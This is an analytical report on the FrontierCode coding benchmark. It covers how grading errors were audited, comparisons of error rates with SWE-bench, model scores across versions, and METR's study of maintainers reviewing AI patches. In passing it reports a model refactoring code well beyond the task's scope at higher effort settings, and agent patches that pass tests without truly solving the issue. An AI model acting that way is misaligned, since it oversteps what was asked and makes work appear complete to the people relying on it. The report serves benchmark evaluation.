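Each author belongs to a "pod" of contributors with an experienced lead, who reviews the whole task and sends it back for changes, usually several times. Once the lead is satisfied, a Cognition researcher does a final review with the lead and the author. Any reviewer can return the task for revision at any stage.

Reviewers can catch both kinds of error, and they are especially useful for spotting requirements that seem obvious only to the author. But few of them will know the project well enough to dispute the maintainer's taste, and if they read the rubric before attempting the task, they may overestimate how easy it is to infer an unstated requirement.

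Solving the task avoids the second problem, at least if the solver hasn't seen the rubric. Cognition's researchers solve a random subset of tasks to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. A competent programmer who follows the prompt and still fails a blocker has probably found a false negative. Because the subset is random, finding that three of 20 tasks were unfair, for instance, would suggest that roughly 15% of the others are too. The launch post doesn't give the size of the subset or the results.

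Scale AI and Reflection AI used a stricter version of this check when they repaired SWE-bench Pro. They gave each revised instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, and released the revision only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). The repair took 23 engineers 404 hours, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks they had to rule on, including the second engineer's attempt. FrontierCode's tasks get more than 40 hours each, but most may never have been attempted by someone who didn't know the answer.

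None of FrontierCode's steps seems designed to catch inconsistent grading. If the model judge gives the same patch a 6 in one run and a 7 in another, grading four sample solutions once each won't reveal it. The author would have to grade each of them many times.

### The audits for version 2.0

An author can also mistakenly believe that the reference solution is correct. They will then write tests that agree with it, and a hack report won't help, because they judge every other solution by the same mistaken standard.

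For version 2.0, Cognition audited the prompts, reference solutions and grading criteria more rigorously. This kind of audit can catch problems like the security vulnerability that an agent found in one project's own code. The project's maintainers had merged the code without noticing the vulnerability, so another maintainer reviewing the task might well have missed it too.

People still need to check what automated audits find. Two audits that relied heavily on language models supplied the 200 tasks in the SWE-bench Pro repair, and engineers rejected the complaints about 45 of them. Models also flag faulty tasks for the wrong reasons. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites Task Verification Bench, which tests automated auditors on defects that benchmark maintainers have acknowledged. Counting every flag on a defective task as a detection overstated the share of defects the auditors had found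 by up to 54 percentage points.

### What the 81% figure means

Cognition's main evidence that this work reduces grading errors is an 81% figure, which Lu and colleagues state in two different ways. The summary at the top of the launch post says FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, where a false positive is a bad patch that passes. Later, they claim 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", without specifying which ones, and they count both false positives and false negatives as misclassifications.

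The figure comes from an analysis of agent trajectories, the records of what agents did during their runs. A chart in the post shows false positive and false negative rates for each benchmark. The surrounding text omits the number of trajectories and tasks, the names of the models, and who decided which patches were really correct.

The figure's meaning depends heavily on who decided which trajectories were correct, and by what standard. If "correct" meant only that the code works, the figure doesn't measure how well FrontierCode grades readability or design, where a language model does much of the judging. If it meant "mergeable", somebody had to judge that, and even maintainers are inconsistent. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written pull requests that projects had already merged. If the people checking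 the trajectories used FrontierCode's own rubrics as a guide, they would have tended to agree with its grades.

A relative reduction also means little without the starting error rate. Suppose an older benchmark misgrades 400 of 1,000 runs. An 81% reduction would leave 76 errors, or 7.6%, which is a lot when a few points separate the leading models. If the older benchmark misgraded only ten runs, the same reduction would leave about two errors, but the older benchmark would already have been good enough.

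The benchmark's difficulty can also distort the comparison. The invented example below assumes that both graders pass every good patch, so their only errors are false positives.

| | Older benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches that pass | 600 | 150 |
| Bad patches among those that pass | 60 | 15 |
| **False positives as a share of all runs** | **6%** | **1.5%** |
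| **Share of bad patches that pass** | **13%** | **1.7%** |
| **Share of passing patches that are bad** | **10%** | **10%** |

The harder benchmark's false positives are 75% lower as a share of all runs and 87% lower as a share of all bad patches, which is the usual definition of a false positive rate. Yet a passing patch is just as likely to be bad on either benchmark. FrontierCode is harder than SWE-bench Pro, so part of its 81% figure could come from the same effect. Someone deciding whether to trust a passing patch needs to know the share of passing patches that are bad.

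Lu and colleagues conclude that FrontierCode gives "the most accurate ranking currently available". Fewer grading errors make a ranking more accurate, but its accuracy also depends on the number of tasks. Diamond has 50 tasks, and the choice of those tasks is enough to make a score uncertain by several points.

The 81% figure also dates from June and version 1.0. If the jump in scores between versions 1.0 and 1.1 came mainly from correcting unfair criteria, the original checks must have missed many false negatives.

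### Wrongly solved issues in SWE-bench Verified

Outside researchers have measured grading errors in the older benchmarks, whose tasks are public. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined three coding tools' patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench grades a patch by running only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang and colleagues started by running all of each project's tests, and 7.8% of the "solved" patches failed. The tools' scores fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points. FrontierCode can catch such failures with a command check that runs the full test suite.

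They then looked for faults that no existing test would reveal. Their program, PatchDiff, finds functions that a patch affects and prompts a language model to write tests that give different results on the tool's patch and the human fix. It found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. In one case, from SymPy, creating a point under a certain setting raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when there were none. The tool's patch skipped the check whenever that setting was on, which removed the false error but also let SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

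A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. From the clear cases, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by around six points. If the 51 uncertain patches were also wrong, the share would be closer to 30%.

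The uncertain cases show that a grader's error rate is hard to measure when the task description is vague. FrontierCode's prompts are deliberately short, so an outsider would probably find it even harder to tell which of its verdicts are wrong. FrontierCode has the advantage that maintainers can settle these questions, and any credible audit would need them to do so.

Grading errors can also change how tools compare. Two of the tools were 7.2 points apart on the official score. Removing all the patches that behaved differently shrank the gap to 2.2 points, because the leading tool had produced more of them.

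### Error rates in SWE-bench Pro

Datacurve has published absolute error rates for SWE-bench Pro and its own benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on them three times, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24%. For DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

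Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result, and 30 tasks is a small sample. If every run of a task tended to get the same wrong verdict, the 24% could easily be off by eight points or more. But the judge's mistakes can't explain the whole difference, because the same judge almost always agreed with DeepSWE's tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), another model-based audit with some human review, supports the same conclusion. It scored the quality of each task's tests and kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 461 of SWE-bench Pro's 731.

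With these rates, the two versions of Cognition's claim lead to very different results. If both rates are shares of all runs, SWE-bench Pro gets 32.5% of its verdicts wrong. If FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors of both kinds, it gets about 6% wrong. If only its false positives are 81% lower and it rejects good patches as often as SWE-bench Pro does, it gets about 26% wrong, which is only 21% fewer errors overall. By Datacurve's own figures, DeepSWE makes about 96% fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro, so "other leading benchmarks" may not have included it.

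Several other audits have counted faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removes a task only if someone has published evidence about that particular task. Dan and colleagues use a much broader standard, counting every task they repaired or removed.

| Audit of the 731 public tasks | Tasks | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| *One to More, More to One*: published evidence for each task | 113 | 15% |
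| OpenAI: automated review with a final human judgement | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI: panel of engineers | 249 | 34% |
| *SWEPatchTest*: tests below its quality threshold | 270 | 37% |
| Dan and colleagues: repaired or removed | 480 | 66% |

The 66% looks much worse than the rest mainly because it includes 247 tasks whose main fault was in the grading software or the container, such as a script that ran far more tests than necessary. Another 21 had miscellaneous changes. The remaining 212 tasks, or 29%, had faults in the instructions or tests, close to OpenAI's estimate of 30%. These are shares of tasks and can't be compared directly with Datacurve's error rates for runs, because a faulty task can still grade many patches correctly.

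Dan and colleagues give examples of both kinds of error. In a task from the project vuls, agents reported an application's name as "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test expected "Sample". In a task from flipt, the agent had to add a cache, a store of data for quick reuse, but the tests checked only how the code handled errors, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

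In SWE-bench Pro, unfair rejections are more common than unfair passes. Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks whose tests require something the instructions don't state, compared with 34 whose tests check too little. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes a separate project that revised 102 of the tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. Datacurve's rates also show more false negatives than false positives. If the 81% applies only to false positives, it leaves out the more common kind of error.

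False negatives are a particular concern for FrontierCode because its prompts leave requirements unstated. Cognition could measure them without publishing the tasks. It could give a random sample of prompts to programmers who haven't seen the rubrics, then ask the relevant projects' maintainers to judge the patches that the grader rejects.

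## What models have scored and how the rankings compare

### The launch results

Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three task sets when FrontierCode appeared in June 2026. Lu and colleagues reported that it scored 13.4% on Diamond, against 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 4.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.8% for the open model Kimi K2.6. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended, compared with 16% and 37% for Kimi K2.6.

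The lead lasted one day. On 9 June, Digital Applied listed Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 at 29.3% on Diamond, more than double the previous record, and 46.3% on Main.

### How much of the rise on version 1.1 came from the revision

By late October the best score on Main was 54.6%, from Claude Opus 5.5. That is about 20 points above Opus 4.8's 34.3% in June, but part of the difference comes from the move to version 1.1, which also raised the scores of unchanged models.

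Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists Opus 4.8 at 46.5% on version 1.1 Main, the same figure Pan and colleagues gave in July. Cognition ran and scored the tests behind both figures, so they don't independently confirm each other. Anthropic calls the figure an overall score, so Pan and colleagues probably used "pass rate" loosely.

Three models have scores on both versions of Main:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change (points) |
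|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.3% | 53.5% | +7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | 46.5% | +12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.5% | 43.0% | +17.5 |

Opus 5.5 scored 20.3 points higher in October than Opus 4.8 did in June. About 12 of those points come from the benchmark's revision and about eight from better models. Fable 5 is arguably the fairer starting point, since it was the best model in June. It scores 53.5% on version 1.1, and Opus 5.5 scores 1.1 points higher, which is less than the noise between runs.

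Other developers narrowed the gap on version 1.1 with the leader, whose scores had almost stopped rising. OpenAI went from 43.0% with GPT-5.5 to 53.3% with GPT-6 Astra, and the Kimi models went from 30.1% (K2.7 Code) to 44.2% (K3).

Opus 4.8's Extended score rose from 51.8% in version 1.0 to 59.6% in version 1.1, a smaller gain than on Main. Subtracting Main from Extended, as before, puts its average on the easiest 50 tasks at about 87% in version 1.0 and 86% in version 1.1, so almost all of the increase came from the hardest 100 tasks. Moving tasks between sets can't explain the increase, because Extended contains every task and its average rose too. Corrected grading would fit this pattern well, since a task with an unfair blocker looks hard and would tend to end up in Main.

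The same subtraction gives about 87% on the easiest tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 84% for Claude Opus 5. Both are newer than Opus 4.8, but neither clearly beats it. The remaining failures may come from a few requirements that every model overlooks or from a few that no model could fairly have inferred, but it's impossible to tell which from the totals.

### Why more effort lowered Claude Opus 5's score

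Claude Opus 5 has five effort settings, from "low" to "max". It got its best FrontierCode results at "medium", with 53.4% on Main and 63.6% on Extended. Anthropic reports that the score declined above "high", even though models usually do better when they reason for longer.

It explains that Opus 5 tends to change more than the task requires at higher settings, for example by refactoring nearby code, and that FrontierCode's grader penalises this even if the extra edits are good. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* has an example from Cheng-Yuan Lee, one of FrontierCode's developers. The model solved a task at low effort by changing a single character, but at "xhigh", the second-highest setting, it also refactored 34 lines around the fix.

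When Anthropic added a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task, performance recovered on most of the affected tasks. Anthropic concluded that the decline is not primarily a limitation of the model, but it reported the official scores without the instruction.

That conclusion is right about what Opus 5 can do, since one sentence is enough to get the smaller patch. But FrontierCode is supposed to test whether an agent works out such preferences without being told. Most experienced contributors know that a one-character fix shouldn't come with 34 lines of refactoring. Maintainers who care can add the instruction to their project's guidelines, so the problem is easy to fix once somebody has noticed it.

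According to The Decoder, Opus 5 also dipped slightly at "max" on two other coding benchmarks. On one, Frontier-Bench, Anthropic's own runs scored 44.4% at "xhigh" and 43% at "max", a difference it attributes to noise. Neither dip resembles a peak at "medium". If both versions of Lee's example work, a benchmark that only ran tests would pass both, so this is one of the clearest cases of FrontierCode detecting something that tests miss.

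It also complicates reporting each model at its best setting. The Decoder notes that Anthropic recommends starting at "xhigh" for coding. Anyone who follows that advice without adding the instruction will probably get fewer mergeable patches than the published score implies.

### Scores on version 2.0

Cognition published scores for eight models on both version 1.1 and version 2.0:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change (points) |
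|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

These models score within 11 points of each other on version 1.1. On version 2.0 they span 28 points, with a 14-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and the next model. Because the standard errors are a few points, version 1.1 scores could hardly distinguish neighbouring models, but version 2.0 scores can at least distinguish the top two from the rest.

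The 43% increase in blockers would not widen the gaps between models if the new blockers were no harder than the old ones. By the rough calculation used earlier, Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 would be about 11 points apart, almost the same as before.

If a task has ten independent blockers in version 1.1 and fourteen in version 2.0, Opus 5.5's scores imply that it clears about 94% of blockers in the old version and 95% in the new one. Kimi K3 would drop from about 92% to 88%. Under these assumptions, the new requirements are no harder for Opus 5.5, the strongest model, but Kimi K3 fails blockers about 50% more often in the new version.

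Thoroughness criteria could easily have this effect, since almost any current model can fix the function named in a bug report, but only some will look for the same bug elsewhere. The larger changes in version 2.0 work similarly, because each additional file is another place a model can overlook. Cognition has not published results by type of criterion, which would show how much each change contributed.

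Part of the contrast also comes from version 1.1, which narrowed the spread in scores that version 2.0 later restored. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 fell from 20.8 points on version 1.0 Main to 10.5 after the revision.

SWE-2 fell from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0 because Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition trained it, also dropped. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so Cognition's training added about as much on the new tasks as on the old ones. This is evidence against the possibility that Cognition had trained SWE-2 too closely on the kind of task found in version 1.1.

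### Results since October

The newest scores are in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (24 November 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 still leads on version 2.0 with 47.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon (46.2%), GPT-6.2 Sol (43.8%), Cognition's new SWE-2.1 (41.3%), Grok 4.7 (28.9%), Muse Wonder (25.3%), SWE-2 (24.1%) and Kimi K3.1 (19.9%). The table leaves out Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so Opus 5.5 ranks first only among the models listed.

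The four models that appear in both the October and November tables all scored higher in November, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Cognition may have rerun them or adjusted some criteria. In either case, the 1.1-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon doesn't establish which is better.

SWE-2.1 scored 17 points higher than SWE-2 on FrontierCode, although Cognition trained both from Kimi K3. It improved even more on Terminal-Bench 4.1, from 24.2% to 50.0%, and on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild whole programs, from 17% to 44%. These results make the gain on Cognition's own benchmark less suspect, because training aimed at FrontierCode alone would not explain such broad improvement.

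### What the scores cost

At launch, GPT-5.5 used as little as a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.8, and Lu and colleagues considered it the better value, but that also depends on how many attempts it takes to get a passing patch. On Diamond, Opus 4.8's pass rate of 14.5% means it needs about seven attempts for each patch that clears the blockers, while GPT-5.5, at 6.4%, needs about sixteen. Even if every Opus run uses four times as many tokens, a passing patch from Opus takes only about 1.8 times as many. Someone also has to review the attempts to find the good patch, and reading sixteen attempts at a hard task will usually cost far more than the tokens.

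In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, an early customer says the model approaches Fable's level on FrontierCode 1.1 at half the cost. This matches the published figures, in which the two models score 53.4% and 53.5% on Main and Opus 5's tokens cost half as much as Fable's.

Cognition made a similar case for SWE-2 in September. On version 1.1 Main, it scored nearly the same as Claude Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost, and came within a few points of GPT-6 Astra at a quarter of the cost. At medium effort, SWE-2 scored higher than Cognition's previous model, SWE-1.7, and cost 81% less. Much of the saving came from less unfocused exploration. SWE-2 took an average of 53 steps per run, compared with 127 for SWE-1.7, and made its first real edit after a median of 18 steps instead of 48.

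Seven weeks later, Astra's lead over SWE-2 had grown from 3.3 points on version 1.1 to 18.9 on version 2.0. On version 1.1, SWE-2 was nearly as good as Astra for a quarter of the price, but the tasks hardly separated the two models, and that result would have misled a buyer who needed a model for harder work.

On version 2.0, Cognition names the models on the "Pareto frontier", meaning no other model is both cheaper and better. Opus 5.5 is at the expensive end, and Luna, Haiku and Sol are at the cheap end. Cognition singles out GPT-6.1 Sol as particularly strong for its cost.

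### Do test-graded benchmarks rank models differently?

If FrontierCode measures something that tests miss, it might rank models differently from benchmarks that use only tests. Cognition's announcement of SWE-2 lists scores for seven models on FrontierCode and two test-only benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4. Ranks are in brackets.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
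|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% (1) | 74.1% (1) | 57.9% (1) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% (2) | 67.4% (6) | 55.8% (2) |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% (3) | 73.0% (2) | 27.3% (4) |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.0% (4) | 67.5% (5) | 20.3% (6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% (5) | 72.7% (3) | 37.3% (3) |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% (6) | 68.5% (4) | 21.5% (5) |
| SWE-1.7 | 42.0% (7) | 37.7% (7) | 7.6% (7) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then:

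$$
r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}
$$

The squared rank differences between FrontierCode and DeepSWE add up to 26, mostly because Fable 5.1 is second on one and sixth on the other. That gives a rank correlation of 0.54. For FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4, the sum is 10 and the correlation is 0.82.

Seven models are too few to support firm conclusions from these correlations. If the rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation of 0.54 or more about 12% of the time, and 0.82 or more about 2% of the time. A single model can also change the correlations considerably. SWE-1.7 comes last in every ranking, and removing it lowers the correlations to 0.26 and 0.71. Removing Fable 5.1 instead raises the correlation with DeepSWE to 0.83. Fable 5.1 is so close to Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 on DeepSWE that scoring 1.2 points higher there would raise the correlation from 0.54 to 0.75.

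The seven models aren't independent of each other. SWE-2 is Kimi K3 with further training, two of the seven are Cognition's, and two are OpenAI's. Cognition also chose which models to show.

Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.54 doesn't set FrontierCode apart from test-graded benchmarks, which correlate with each other about as weakly. In the same table, the correlation between DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4 is 0.61. The disagreement is sharper in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, where, among the four models compared, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks last on SWE-bench Pro, first on DeepSWE and third on FrontierCode. Even FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 correlate imperfectly, at 0.83 across the eight models that Cognition ran on both.

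Coding benchmarks rank models similarly when the models differ widely in ability. The eight models in Pan and colleagues' July table score from 9.4% to 46.5% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, and their ranking has a correlation of 0.88 with the one on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 0.83 with the one on SWE-bench Multilingual. A much better model is better at nearly everything, so any reasonable coding benchmark will rank it higher.

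Large reversals between pairs of models are more interesting than the overall correlation. In the November results, Kimi K3.1 scored 21 points higher than Grok 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.1 but nine points lower on FrontierCode 2.0. Noise is unlikely to explain a reversal that large. Kimi K3.1 may be good at reaching a clearly specified goal but poor at inferring what a maintainer wants, which is the distinction Cognition intended to capture. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, prompt length and possibly harness, any of which could favour one model.

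Cognition could separate these explanations by using its existing runs to rank the models twice, once by the share of runs that pass the hidden tests and once by the share that clear every blocker. The tasks, prompts and harnesses would be identical, so any change in the order would come from the criteria that tests don't cover.

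## Does the score match what maintainers would decide?

Even if a benchmark ranks models differently from tests, its grades can still differ from maintainers' decisions. Checking this requires showing maintainers the same patches and comparing their decisions with the grades. METR (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified, three months before FrontierCode appeared.

### METR's review of SWE-bench patches

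METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the patches for these issues.

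The maintainers reviewed each patch as a pull request in a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. They did not know whether a person or a model had written the patch. They accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. They often saw several patches for one issue, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

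The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, again without being told which patches these were, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

The main result is a gap of 24.2 percentage points (standard error 2.7) between the test scores and the adjusted acceptance rates. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. Together with the 68% baseline, these two gaps imply the following averages for the five models:

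| | Share of AI patches | Gap from tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pass the tests | about 57% | |
| Maintainers would merge, adjusted | about 33% | 24.2 points |
| Maintainers would merge, unadjusted | about 22% | 34.9 points |

So the maintainers rejected about 61% of the patches that had passed the tests, or about 43% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that "roughly half" would not be merged.

The finding that more than half of passing SWE-bench patches are unmergeable comes from METR, although some headlines in June 2026 credited it to FrontierCode. Lu and colleagues cite METR's experiments as a reason for building a new benchmark.

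The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly solving the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from broken code to working code that was badly written or ignored the project's standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models. FrontierCode's emphasis on quality therefore addresses a real cause of rejection, though some of the rejected patches had bugs that better tests would have caught.

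METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Few SWE-bench tasks are long enough to estimate these numbers precisely, but the difference is large.

### How far the result can be trusted

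As METR acknowledges, the standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include uncertainty in the human baseline. With only 47 patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 17 and 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, about 50% of test-passing patches would have deserved merging, not 57%, and a substantial gap would remain in either case.

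Some conditions helped the agents. METR told the reviewers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any, and removed stray debugging files from the patches. Other conditions hurt the agents. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. The projects' automated checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so reviewers had only METR's assurance that the patches had passed the tests. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since these are part of the projects they maintain.

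The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so "roughly half" may not hold for current agents. The study also doesn't show whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

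### Maintainers disagree about good code

The human baseline is a bigger problem for FrontierCode than for SWE-bench, because FrontierCode is supposed to predict a decision that maintainers don't make consistently. Projects had merged all 47 human patches, yet METR's maintainers would have sent back about 15 of them.

Some of those 15 rejections may have causes other than a difference in taste, such as the missing automated checks or standards that had changed since the merge. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to mergeable. But FrontierCode's blockers often concern the last 10%, as the `LOG_WARNING()` requirement does.

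Lu and colleagues claim that any pull request meeting a task's criteria "would actually be approved". That could be true of the maintainer who wrote the criteria and false of a colleague on the same project. Suppose the rubric passes 50 of 100 patches, and a second maintainer accepts 68% of those, the rate at which METR's reviewers agreed with past merges. Suppose also that the second maintainer accepts 32% of the patches the rubric fails, a number invented for this example:

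| | Second maintainer accepts | Second maintainer rejects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rubric passes the patch | 34 | 16 |
| Rubric fails the patch | 16 | 34 |

The rubric and the second maintainer each accept 50 of the 100 patches, but their verdicts differ on 32. A FrontierCode score could therefore accurately estimate how often maintainers accept a model's work without reliably predicting whether they would accept a particular patch.

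The real rate of agreement could be higher than 68%, because FrontierCode runs the build and linter that METR's reviewers didn't have, and its authors spend days thinking about what should block a merge. It could also be lower, because FrontierCode deliberately includes questions of design and scope, where maintainers differ most. METR's data can't settle this, because METR compared each reviewer with a past decision and, where it had two maintainers for one project, divided the patches between them.

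A broader objection is that code quality is too subjective to measure. The Context describes a Hacker News commenter who doubted that quality could be measured in AI code, since people can't agree on it in human code. It argues that measurement doesn't need universal agreement, but adds that FrontierCode's quality control makes subjective judgements traceable without making them objective.

METR's results support that middle position. Maintainers who weren't told who had written each patch rejected about 61% of the test-passing AI patches and 32% of the human patches, which had already been merged. If their judgement were arbitrary, the two rates would be about the same. But 32% is far too high a rejection rate for merged code to treat any one reviewer's verdict as fact.

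### The missing blind test

Cognition does not appear to have compared FrontierCode's grades with new decisions by maintainers who can't see those grades. Lu and colleagues describe no such comparison in the launch post, and Cognition refers readers to the same post for version 2.0's quality control. The post quotes four maintainers who praise the benchmark, including one who writes that it "grades like a tech lead", but all four helped build it, so their praise isn't independent evidence.

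A good test would have the maintainer who wrote each task review agents' patches without seeing the rubric's grades. This would show whether the rubric captures that maintainer's judgement, and Cognition would need to fix the rubric if it didn't. Another maintainer of the same project could then review the same patches to show how widely that judgement is shared. No rubric could satisfy both maintainers if only the second disagreed with the grades.

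The patches should include ones that failed. Lu and colleagues promise that passing patches would be approved, but most runs on the hardest tasks fail, so even a small share of unfair failures could put the score well below the share of patches maintainers would accept. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 14.5% of its runs on Diamond. If maintainers accepted every passing patch and one in ten failing ones, they would accept about 23% of its patches, more than one and a half times the pass rate.

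This study could be fairly small. One hundred passing patches, each from a different task, would be enough to estimate maintainers' acceptance rate to within about ten percentage points. Another hundred would do the same for failing patches. Cognition already has the patches and knows the maintainers.

### One attempt without feedback

Like FrontierCode, METR's study judges only an agent's first submission, so METR does not claim that agents cannot pass review. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

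In an earlier experiment, reported in METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the patches themselves and considered none mergeable as submitted, although four had passed all the human-written tests.

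All four of those patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting, linting or type problems, two had other quality problems, and one had a fault in its core behaviour that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make them mergeable, about a third of the time an average issue had taken from scratch. Four patches is a very small sample, and the researchers were guessing at repair times in projects they don't maintain. Still, a patch that saves two-thirds of the work is useful, and it could easily score zero under FrontierCode's rules.

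The March 2026 study also supports this. When patches that maintainers rate more than 80% of the way to mergeable count as successes, the unadjusted gap between maintainers' judgments and test scores falls from 34.9 points to 23.8. Patches that were nearly ready therefore account for roughly a third of the gap.

A commenter on Hacker News suggested giving a language model part of the rubric and having it act as the reviewer, to measure how much help each agent needs to produce an acceptable patch. Cognition's Shawn Wang agreed this would be interesting but said it would be harder to measure and automate. He also argued that an agent people can leave alone is more valuable, because someone who has to steer each agent can't run many at once.

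Wang's argument is reasonable for a company that sells such an agent, but it makes FrontierCode less useful to everyone else. Two models with the same score may be very different to work with if one fixes its patch after a single comment and the other gets stuck. Cognition could learn a good deal by turning each failed blocker into a review comment, allowing one revision, and reporting the scores from before and after. In Anthropic's experience, Claude Opus 5 mostly recovered after one added instruction about scope, which suggests that the second score could be much higher.

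### Projects with different standards

FrontierCode's well-known projects may also be stricter than most. METR warned in its 2025 study that large, mature projects need unusually high standards for documentation, tests and formatting because hundreds of people contribute to them. Plenty of software doesn't need such high standards. For example, the two developers of a company's internal reporting tool may care only that it works on time.

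Standards vary even among popular projects. In the March 2026 study, the adjusted gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences could reflect the reviewers as much as the projects. Either way, it is risky to apply a score to a different codebase.

Some requirements should carry over to company code better than others. Almost every team wants an agent to fix both copies of a bug and leave the import tool working, but fewer would reject a patch over how it prints the second line of a warning. A model's FrontierCode score would be easier to apply if Cognition reported how often each type of blocker caused a failure, because a team could then ignore the failures that wouldn't matter to it.

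Wang seems to recognise the limitation. He told Hacker News readers that he wanted funding for a private version of FrontierCode based on real problems from enterprise customers. That version would cover company code but would be even harder for outsiders to check.

METR also points out that open-source maintainers could change what they accept as agents write and review more of the code. If agents do most of the future maintenance, a maintainer might care less about how easily people can read the code. A rubric written in 2026 would then reflect a preference that its author had dropped.

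### Secret tasks

Lu and colleagues wrote at launch that they had no current plan to publish FrontierCode's tasks, though any model developer could have its models evaluated. On Hacker News, Wang answered "yep" when asked whether Cognition planned to release the tasks. The Context noted the contradiction and argued that benchmarks built on subjective judgement most need an outside audit.

FrontierCode's tasks are secret, which should protect the benchmark from the contamination that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified only because its tasks were public. If a FrontierCode task contained an unfair blocker like the `get_annotation` test, nobody outside Cognition and its contributors could find it.

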